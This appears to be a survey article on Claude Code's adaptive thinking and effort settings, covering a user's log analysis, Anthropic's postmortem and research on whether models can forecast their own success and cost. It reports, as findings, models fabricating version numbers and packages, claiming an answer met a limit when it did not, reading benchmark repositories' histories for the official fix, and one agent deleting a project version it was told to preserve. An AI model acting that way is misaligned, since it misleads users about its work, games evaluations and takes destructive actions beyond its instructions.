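| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are mostly mechanical counts, so it matters little that Claude wrote the analysis. Something had clearly changed in Vanik's sessions by March, when Claude made one in three edits to files it hadn't read. An agent that edits this way is guessing about the surrounding code.

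Vanik also estimated how much Claude had been thinking. After early March, the logs no longer contained the text of the reasoning, but every block still had a signature, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that gets longer as the reasoning does. In the 7,146 blocks where Vanik had both, the correlation between the two lengths was 0.97. By this measure, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to 720 in late February and about 600 after March 12. Most of the drop therefore came before Anthropic lowered the default effort.

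Cherny objected that the missing text had probably misled the analysis, because Claude may not have realised that the reasoning still existed. This objection is weak against an estimate based on signatures, which also covers the hidden blocks. A better objection is that shorter blocks aren't necessarily a fault, since adaptive thinking is supposed to use less reasoning on easy steps. The estimate also leaves out requests on which Claude didn't think at all, because they produce no block to count in the median.

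The comparison between periods is weaker than it looks in the table. Judging by the table's percentages, Claude made only about 1,200 edits in the good period, compared with about 15,000 between March 8 and March 23. Vanik also went from running one to three agents at a time on two parts of one project in February to running at least five to ten at once across ten projects in March. Some of the extra errors may come from harder or less familiar work, or from Vanik having less time to guide each agent.

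The same expansion affects the most dramatic figure in the analysis. Vanik's estimated usage at list prices rose from $345 in February to $42,121 in March, although Vanik wrote about as many prompts in both months. The analysis attributes a five- to tenfold increase to the extra agents and projects, and most of the rest to failed attempts and corrections, but nobody measured that split.

Another finding is less convincing on a closer look. Vanik wrote a script that stopped Claude from ending its work early with phrases such as "should I continue?" The script did this 173 times between March 8 and March 25 and never before then. But Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script's design partly explains the earlier count of zero.

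The analysis also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times, but the logs provide little support for this. After the reasoning disappeared from view, the highest hourly median signature length was 8.8 times the lowest, up from 2.6 times before. However, the highest median was at 1 a.m., an hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again.

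### Five transcripts at high effort

Cherny's first reply to the issue explained the two changes to the defaults and told users how to raise the effort level. Cherny also asked Hacker News users for examples of bad sessions, and one of them, JamesSwift, supplied five.

Later the same day, after reading all five, Cherny reported that every request in them had used high effort, so the lower default couldn't be the cause. Claude had made up a version number for the programming interface of Stripe, a payments company. It had also invented part of the code that identifies a saved version of a program, and a list of software packages. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns with these fabrications, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said that adaptive thinking seemed to be allocating too little reasoning to certain turns and that the team was investigating.

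As a temporary workaround, Cherny recommended a setting called CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING, which gives Claude a fixed reasoning budget. JamesSwift tried it and posted several more bad sessions, including one in which Claude made up an answer without researching anything. JamesSwift decided it was "safe to say that disabling adaptive thinking isnt the answer here". Another user found that the same setting made a huge difference.

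Vanik, who wrote the log analysis, had already tried maximum effort with adaptive thinking off. In the thread under bcherny's first comment, Vanik wrote that thinking had stayed shallow for a month even with those settings. If that is right, neither adaptive thinking nor the lower default effort explains the results from those sessions, but the analysis doesn't record which sessions they were.

An engineer's blog post, *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), describes one user who saw no fabrications in 20 hours with the workaround but used 30–40% more tokens. It also notes that on Opus 4.6, Claude can reason between actions only in adaptive mode, so the workaround guarantees some reasoning at the start but removes the reasoning that might follow a surprising file or a failed test. This could explain why the workaround helped only some people, and it makes the workaround a poor test of whether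 adaptive thinking was at fault. The engineer kept adaptive thinking on and added a script that switches it off for individual sessions.

The five transcripts suggest a link between the errors and the missing reasoning because both occurred on the same turns. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other turns had no reasoning, which Cherny didn't report. If Claude skipped reasoning on 20% of turns, the chance that three unrelated errors would all fall on those turns is 0.2³, or less than 1%. If it skipped reasoning on 60%, the chance is about 22%. A high share is quite possible because Claude often skips reasoning when it processes the result of an action.

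JamesSwift also chose these sessions because they had gone badly. A fair test would need ordinary sessions too, including all the turns where Claude skipped reasoning and was right. Cherny compared turns with no reasoning to turns with deep reasoning, which leaves out those in between.

The fabricated details are all things a programmer would look up rather than work out, which may matter more than the number of tokens. Thinking for longer about a version number doesn't reveal it, but a moment's thought might lead Claude to run a command or open the documentation. If so, the missing reasoning led to fabrications by making Claude less likely to check.

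### What Anthropic's postmortem leaves out

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all of which Anthropic had already reversed or fixed.

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4–April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26–April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
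| Limit on length in the system prompt | April 16–20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic called the lower default effort the wrong tradeoff. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but users reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most users kept the default. It then made high effort the default again, and set the default for Opus 4.7 to xhigh. So even when Claude decides how long to think, the results depend heavily on an effort level that the provider picked and few users change.

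When a session has been idle for more than an hour, its text has left the cache and Claude has to process it again at full price. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once at that point. The bug made Claude Code delete it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also caused more cache misses, which probably explains why some users' allowances ran out sooner.

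The length limit was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause. Willison (2026) took the postmortem to mean that the faults lay in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. That is a fair summary, but it doesn't explain the five transcripts. JamesSwift's sessions ran at high effort, which rules out the first cause, and they took place before the length limit existed, so only the bug could have contributed.

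*Thinking Depth Regression*, whose author first blamed adaptive thinking and later withdrew the claim, suggests that the bug may have looked the same from outside. This is possible, but the fit isn't obvious, because the bug removed reasoning that Claude had produced on earlier turns, while Cherny described turns on which Claude produced none. Losing its earlier reasoning may make a model less likely to reason again, but Anthropic reported no such effect.

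The team may also have investigated Cherny's suspicion and rejected it. Or it may have left adaptive thinking out because the postmortem covers changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April. If adaptive thinking had misjudged a small share of requests since February, that would be a standing weakness of the mode and wouldn't belong in the postmortem. Anthropic said that its API, the interface developers use to reach the models directly, was unaffected. This makes a sudden fault in adaptive thinking less likely, but it is little evidence about whether there was a steady rate of error.

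Anthropic's three causes also don't explain an early drop in Vanik's logs. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the week after, about two weeks before the first of those causes. The logs end on April 1, so the length limit came too late to affect them, and the bug could affect only their last few days. The timing of the drop fits adaptive thinking better, but it fits Opus 4.6 equally well, because the model and the mode were released together. The drop might also only reflect a change in Vanik's work.

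Adaptive thinking probably skipped reasoning on some turns that needed it, since Cherny found three likely cases in five sessions. There is no good estimate of how often this happened, and the wider complaints have better-documented causes. It is also unclear whether a fixed budget would have done better overall, because users who tried one disagreed about whether it helped, and none published a comparison on the same tasks.

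### Why wrongly skipped reasoning is hard to notice

Too much reasoning is easy to notice because it takes time and costs money. Users of Opus 4.6 complained when the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic lowered the default within a month. Too little reasoning is harder to notice because it produces a quick, confident answer, which looks like a good answer to an easy question. A company that responds to complaints will therefore tend to hear about overthinking first.

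Claude must also decide whether a question needs reasoning before it has done any. If it mistakes a hard question for an easy one, it skips the reasoning that might have revealed the mistake. In terms of the decision rule, Claude overestimates its chance of success at low effort, so more effort seems to offer no benefit. This is an inference from how adaptive thinking works, and Anthropic has published no measurement of it.

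If Claude writes faulty code and a test fails, it sees the error message and can reason about the mistake before its next action. But an invented version number may cause no error for weeks. Of the three fabrications Cherny found, the package list was perhaps the most likely to fail immediately, since installing a package that doesn't exist produces an error.

Token counts only help a little. The API reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, so a developer can find every request on which Claude didn't think, but many of those requests didn't need any thinking. *Thinking Depth Regression* recommends looking at what the agent does instead. For example, software can detect an edit to a file that Claude never opened, and can refuse to publish code that hasn't passed a review at maximum effort. These checks work whatever caused the carelessness, but they only catch mistakes that leave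 this kind of trace.

### Evidence from newer models

Anthropic has changed its description of adaptive thinking since the dispute. In July 2026, it still told developers that Claude always thinks at xhigh and max effort, and almost always at high. The current guide now says that no effort level guarantees thinking on every request. Even at max, Claude can skip thinking when a request only processes the result of an action. JamesSwift's sessions had already contained turns without reasoning at high effort. The new wording may describe new models or correct the old description.

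Other evidence is mixed. Fable 5.2 seems more inclined to think than its predecessors, since it kept thinking when Anthropic told it not to. But Anthropic warns that at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip searches and checks, or to finish too soon, when an agent's prompt is long. These faults resemble the ones Vanik counted in March, but they occur at a low setting that the developer chose, so they don't show that Claude misjudges requests at its default level.

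Opus 5.5 now defaults to medium effort on the API, the level Anthropic had called the wrong tradeoff for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. A stronger model may need less effort for the same work, so medium effort on a model from autumn 2026 could well involve better judgement than high effort did in February. Experiments can directly measure how each level affects success and cost.

Developers can use their own requests to test whether Claude is right to skip reasoning. Anthropic advises running a sample of requests with and without a change in guidance, then comparing how often Claude thinks, how many tokens it uses and how good the answers are. To find wrongly skipped reasoning, a developer can sample requests that Claude answered without thinking and run each one several times, both unchanged and with an added sentence telling Claude to think hard. Someone who doesn't know which version produced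 each answer then grades them. If the two sets of answers are equally good, Claude was right to skip the reasoning.

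## Whether models can forecast their own success and cost

To choose an effort level well, a model needs to estimate its chance of success and the compute it would use at each level. Claude relies on at least rough estimates of both whenever it skips reasoning on a request that looks simple. Researchers can't observe these estimates directly, but they can ask a model for a forecast before it starts a task and compare the forecast with what happens. They can also give the model a choice that only a good forecaster would make well.

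Models mostly forecast their own success and token use poorly. They overestimate how often they will succeed and underestimate how many tokens they will use. Their forecasts also distinguish poorly between the tasks they will solve and the ones they will fail.

### Ranking and calibration

A model's forecasts are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds, so that it solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Ranking is a separate skill, and a model ranks well if it gives higher forecasts to the tasks it goes on to solve than to those it fails. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

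A model can rank tasks perfectly and still spend the wrong amount. Suppose it has 20 tasks, and solving each is worth $2. At low effort, it has an 80% chance of solving each of ten easier tasks and a 20% chance of solving each of ten harder ones. High effort always succeeds but costs an extra $1, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of success at low effort is below 50%.

| Forecasts for low effort | Easier ten | Harder ten | High effort used on | Value minus extra cost |
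|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 20% | Harder ten | $26 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 60% | Nothing | $20 |
| Underconfident | 40% | 10% | Everything | $20 |

All three sets of forecasts rank the tasks identically, with an AUROC of 0.80. Even accurate forecasts can't reach 1 here, because low effort fails on about two of the easier tasks and succeeds on about two of the harder ones. The overconfident model spends too little and the underconfident one too much, and each ends up $6 worse off.

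Overconfidence can also make a model overspend when it chooses whether to attempt a task. If only low effort were available, at $1 per attempt, the overconfident model would try all 20 tasks and break even. The accurate model would try only the easier ten and come out $6 ahead. An overconfident model is therefore likely to put too little work into tasks that need more effort and to waste money on tasks it should skip.

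Calibration is much easier to repair than ranking. If a model solves only half the tasks to which it gives a 90% chance of success, software can treat its 90% as 50%. Such a correction doesn't help if the model gives the same forecast to tasks it will solve and tasks it will fail.

### An early, more hopeful result

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters. The models could also judge fairly well whether their own answers were correct, especially after seeing several other answers they had given to the same question.

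The researchers then trained models to forecast, from the question alone, whether their answers would be correct. This worked well on questions like those in the training data. A model trained only on trivia could also partly separate the mathematics and code questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that such a model may have learned how hard questions are in general, rather than which ones it can answer itself. To check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at forecasting its own results than the other's, which suggests that the models had learned a little about their own abilities.

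These were all short questions with short answers. An agent that repairs a program may take dozens of actions, and its success depends on what it finds along the way, so there is less reason to expect good forecasts.

### Forecasts and contracts for coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The researchers turned reasoning off, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast. The prompt warned that failing a task the model had expected to solve would be "a very costly mistake".

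Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models were generally no better at forecasting. The Claude family was an exception: overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and ranking seemed to improve. But most Claude models ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

In a second experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts. It could decline each one or accept it, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the model's context, so it could learn from them.

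GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero, about the same as a fixed policy's. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting roughly half of its offers by the fifth contract. Its profit rose even though its ranking did not improve, much as in the example above, where the ranking stays the same and better-calibrated forecasts are worth $6. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but all the models remained overconfident, with average forecasts above 50%.

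The models' decisions were reasonable given their own forecasts. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its confidence was above a cautious threshold and declined the rest. The bad decisions came mainly from bad forecasts, so better forecasts would probably lead to better decisions.

The contracts were also easier to judge than most real work. They came from tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed, so a model only needed to recognise which tasks were hard in general, not which ones suited its particular strengths. The prompt also told models that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

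### How large the overconfidence is on bigger jobs

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 programming tasks that typically require changes to several files. Before the work began, a separate run of the same model read the project, without running any code, and estimated the chance of success. Another run estimated it after seeing the finished code.

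| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The forecasts made after the work were too high by 34 to 55 percentage points. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so it could have marked very few tasks as risky.

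Oddly, all three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing model's estimate of success. In one case, the run that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it couldn't look up. The run that reviewed the finished code estimated 82%, but the code failed. The invented version number in the Claude Code transcripts is a similar case.

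Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the code was correct, reduced the overconfidence. For Opus 4.5 it also raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, although that increase could be chance too. The more critical review cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still be almost useless for deciding which tasks deserve more effort. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average gap between the forecasts it made after the work and its actual success rate was 0.42, and a standard statistical correction reduced this to 0.01. Because the forecasts ranked tasks so poorly, the correction probably moved nearly all of them close to 35%, which is right on average but barely distinguishes one task from another.

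### Forecasts during the work

A model's forecasts of its own success often don't improve as it works on a task. Barkan and colleagues had ten models attempt 499 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and asked them for a new forecast after every action. The Sonnet models became more overconfident along the way, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Just four of the ten models were clearly better at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success at the end than after their first action. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

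Kaddour and colleagues found a shift in the other direction. Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three quarters of the way through, below its real success rate of 27%. The forecasts fell slightly more on tasks it solved than on those it failed, so the later forecasts were no better at distinguishing the two.

These forecasts matter for deciding when to stop. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the model how much more it would need to spend, or whether success was now impossible. In failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run.

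Even late warnings can save tokens. If software had ended each run at the model's first "impossible" warning, it would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A fixed limit would also save tokens on failed runs, so the savings alone don't show that the warnings work better.

### Answering a question or handing it over

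The percentage chance of success that a model states may be a poor guide to what it would do. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore tested behaviour instead of asking for forecasts. Each of 17 models first took a test of difficult science questions and obscure facts, then saw how a simulated teammate had done on similar questions. In the main game, the model could answer each question or pass it to the teammate. The goal was to maximise the team's correct answers.

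A model that can judge its own chances should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Most of the models Ackerman tested did this to some extent, and newer ones did it more. But once Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between a model's choice and its earlier result was never above 0.3.

The models relied heavily on those visible signs and often misread them. Several handed over more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on those questions. Some were also reluctant to hand over anything, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and this was especially common among OpenAI's models. Anthropic similarly found that cheaper models using its advisor tool asked for help too rarely on coding tasks.

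A natural fixed policy for the game is to let the better player answer every question. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat this policy, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone. This is fairly strong evidence against letting these models decide when to delegate. However, the newest of them came out in August 2025, and a simulated teammate in a quiz is very different from a subagent that edits files.

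### What makes an agent's bill hard to predict

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, a model's highest token count on a task was about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases it was 30 times the lowest. Even a perfect forecast of a task's average token use would therefore often be wrong about a particular run.

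Spending more on a task didn't reliably help. When Bai and colleagues ordered the four runs by cost, success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the models tended to reopen and re-edit the same files. The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi K2.

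People's estimates of difficulty don't predict token use well either. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task they expected to take under 15 minutes.

Input accounts for most of the cost. In a detailed analysis of Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though a cached token is far cheaper than an output token. Rereading probably makes up a smaller share of the cost on Fable 5.2, where an output token costs 200 times as much as a cached one, than on Sonnet 5.5, where it costs 50 times as much.

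Rereading is hard to forecast because it grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds g tokens to the conversation, the second step rereads g tokens, the third rereads 2g, and so on. Over K steps, the total is

g × K(K − 1) / 2.

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads all the earlier ones, it rereads 1.56 million tokens over 40 steps and 3.54 million over 60. A model that expects to take 40 steps but takes 60 therefore underestimates the cost of rereading by more than half.

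### Asking an agent for a quote

Bai and colleagues also asked each model to estimate its token use before starting. The model could explore the project and run existing tests, but it couldn't try to fix the bug. The prompt included one worked example and asked for separate estimates for each stage.

The highest correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That accounts for about 15% of the variation between tasks, which might be enough to flag some tasks that will use many tokens, but not to set a budget for each one. Every model also underestimated its use, especially of input tokens. Removing the worked example for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 made the estimates even lower and reduced the correlations to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example did not cause the underestimates.

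Predicting a task's cost also costs money, a problem Horvitz and Breese described in 1990. Sonnet 4.5 spent 32% as much on predicting the cost of a task as on doing it, while Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6%, and its predictions correlated moderately with actual costs, so a cheap estimate is at least possible.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, compared models' own predictions with those of small statistical models trained on records of past runs. At the start of a SWE-bench task, GPT-5.4's prediction was off by 152,000 tokens on average, and the trained predictor, TokenCast, was off by 144,000. Across all the models and tasks, TokenCast was on average 2% less accurate at this point than the best of the other methods. Much of the error at the start therefore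 seems to come from the task rather than from poor self-knowledge.

TokenCast became more accurate than GPT-5.4's own predictions once the work had begun. After each step, its error in predicting the remaining token use averaged 80,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for GPT-5.4. Averaged over four kinds of forecast, from a whole task to a single step, GPT-5.4's error was only 6% smaller than that of a predictor that always gave the median from past runs.

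Models are also too sure of their estimates. Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time, but the ranges given at the start of a task contained it 53% of the time. TokenCast's ranges contained it 82% of the time. In Lin and colleagues' tests, every model underestimated its remaining costs more often than it overestimated them, on every kind of task.

### Whether forecasts are likely to improve

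Models show some signs of getting better at forecasting. Overconfidence fell across successive Claude models in the tests by Barkan and colleagues, predictions of token use improved within the Sonnet family, and newer models did better in Ackerman's game. All of these models are older than Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which may well forecast better. But general ability doesn't seem to make a model good at forecasting. Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how often a model succeeded and how well it judged what was feasible.

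A model's internal activity may also contain more information about its chances of success than its written output does. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the internal activity of small open models as they worked to predict whether they would succeed. These predictions were more accurate than those based only on what the models wrote.

Training can also improve a model's forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for accurate forecasts while it did simulated household tasks, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which a model needs to do when deciding whether to continue or start again.

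To decide how much effort to use, a model must judge both how likely it is to succeed at low effort and how much its chances would improve with more. Testing the second judgment requires letting the model choose an effort level, then running the same tasks at every level to compare its choices with the alternatives.

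## An experiment in which models chose their own effort level

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight models on the same tasks at several effort levels, and separately asked the models to pick a level for each task from its description alone. The models' picks had no consistent advantage over random ones. Starting at low effort and using the highest level only after a failure solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, and often cost less. However, unlike the models' picks, that policy had a second attempt and a perfect check of whether the first had failed.

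### Models, tasks and costs

The four proprietary models are Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called sol, terra and luna in order from most to least expensive. Anyone can download the other four, which are GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The tasks came from four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Runs per effort level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 10 |
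| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 198 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Agent jobs on a computer's command line | 89 | 1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Agent repairs to real software projects | 44 | 1 |

The proprietary models ran with reasoning switched off and at low, medium, high and xhigh effort. Sun and colleagues left out the max level for these models because it was too expensive. The downloadable models ran at levels up to max but have fewer levels, and GLM-5.2 has no reasoning level below high. The cost of a run includes all its input and output tokens at each provider's list prices. The whole project cost about $14,000, which is why each agent task got only one run per level.

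Two of the scoring rules penalized long runs. A SWE-Bench Pro run that passed but cost more than $5 counted as a failure, and Terminal-Bench tasks had time limits. Some failures at high effort may therefore come from running too long rather than from worse work.

Five of the six authors work at Together AI, a company that sells access to downloadable models, and Sun did the research as an intern there. Their advice is mostly to buy less computing, which doesn't obviously serve the company's interest.

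### Tasks that only lower effort solved

More effort usually raised the average score. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-luna solved 49% of tasks at low effort and 71% at xhigh. In mathematics, most of the gain came from turning reasoning on. GPT-5.6-terra got 7% of answers right without reasoning, 90% at low effort and 97% at xhigh.

But at higher effort levels, models failed some tasks that they had solved at lower levels. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at their highest level that they had solved at their lowest.

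Much of this could be luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, whatever the effort level. With one run per level, it will on average solve five tasks at low effort that it fails at high effort, and five others the other way round. Chance could easily produce a loss of eight tasks and a gain of five.

Sun and colleagues checked this with published results from DeepSWE, the benchmark of long programming tasks that Gu and Lin also used. Five of the eight models had four runs per task at each effort level, and a task now counted as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained seven tasks and lost twelve going from high to xhigh. However, chance alone would produce losses at about the same rate, so they are poor evidence that extra effort makes any particular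 task harder to solve.

Other experiments have found clearer harm from higher effort, at least for some models and kinds of work. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, a Gemini model's accuracy on 200 questions fell from 15.5% at low effort to 8% at high effort, while OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74%. In *LOLPlay* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks in the video game League of Legends at low effort and six at high effort. This may be partly because the game continues while the model thinks.

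Extra effort can also narrow a model's attention. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes tasks where an agent must notice a problem nobody assigned to it. At high effort, Kimi K3.1 Pro concentrated on its assigned work, read less of the shared workspace and passed 27% of its runs, compared with 52% at its default setting. The other five models in the study had higher overall teamwork scores at high effort.

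### When more effort meant finding the answer

The SWE-Bench Pro scores were a misleading measure of the effect of effort, because the benchmark's copies of the software projects included their history, which could contain the official fix for the bug. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh.

Sun and colleagues therefore reran the 44 tasks without the history and with restricted internet access. The table compares each model's lowest reasoning level with the highest level tested.

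| Model | Original: lowest → highest | Corrected: lowest → highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61% → 77% | 59% → 59% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 57% → 73% | 50% → 61% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39% → 84% | 48% → 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% → 80% | 57% → 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66% → 70% | 55% → 43% |
| Inkling | 18% → 66% | 25% → 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% → 93% | 55% → 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59% → 84% | 55% → 73% |

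The average gain from using the highest effort level fell from 26 percentage points to 8, and for GPT-5.6-sol it disappeared. Each task is worth 2.3 points, so the figures for individual models are rough, but all eight did worse at their highest level once they couldn't look up the fix.

A benchmark that lets models look up existing answers overstates how much extra effort helps with problems nobody has solved yet, although looking for an existing answer is often sensible in real work. In the corrected version, GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find an answer online on 68% of tasks at xhigh effort, but the restrictions blocked every attempt.

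### What the extra effort costs on easy tasks

To measure waste, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, since more effort couldn't have improved the result. Raising effort from low to xhigh on Terminal-Bench multiplied the cost of these tasks by 2.51 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.04 for Claude Sonnet 5. In the most extreme case across the benchmarks, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

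Sonnet 5 had adaptive thinking on at every effort level except "none", so it could think less on easy tasks. Yet it spent three times as much on them at xhigh as at low effort. It may have adjusted somewhat to each task, but not nearly enough to cancel the effect of the setting. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effort level works more like a multiplier on compute than a budget the model uses only when needed.

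Much of the extra cost of running agents at higher effort comes from taking more steps. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol always solved, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. The number of calls to the model nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and the cost of input rose from $0.17 to $0.60 because the model reread a longer conversation.

Switching reasoning off can also raise costs, because the model may take more steps. GPT-5.6-luna made an average of 21.5 calls per always-solved task without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Rereading its own work cost far more than skipping the reasoning saved. Low effort can also be less efficient than medium. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium.

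Extra effort can be worth its high cost on harder tasks. Martin reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 11.5% of the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, at low effort for $5.35 per task. At max effort it solved 30.9% for $19.00 per task. Each additional solution therefore cost about $70, which is cheap if it replaces a day of a programmer's time.

### More checking, and longer runs

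To see how effort changes an agent's behaviour, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs by type. The largest change was in evaluation steps, which include planning a check, running it and comparing the result with the expected one. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, it averaged 6.6 evaluation steps at the lowest level and 12.3 at the highest.

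*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found a similar pattern in 880 Claude Code runs with Opus 4.8. Between low and xhigh effort, actions per run rose from 31 to 54, and the share of runs in which Claude reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%. But Claude ran only slightly more formal tests, and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the extra work was reading and inspection, which can miss errors that a test would catch.

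In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol reported at its highest effort that its answer met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's check rejected it. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a software project. At max effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a version it was supposed to preserve. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* warns of a related problem, in which the model finds the right answer, keeps verifying it and then wrongly rejects it.

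When a model stops working can matter more than its effort level. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to build software for running AI models and was scored on how much money the software would earn. It was told to use all the available time but stopped early in every run below max effort. It worked for 3.8 hours at low effort, 9.4 at medium, 7.2 at high and 10.9 at xhigh. Earnings rose with the hours worked rather than with the effort level, and the high-effort run cost less than the medium one. There was only one run per level, so the order may be due to chance, but the results show that an effort level can have only loose control over a long job.

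### Why users can't learn the right level from experience

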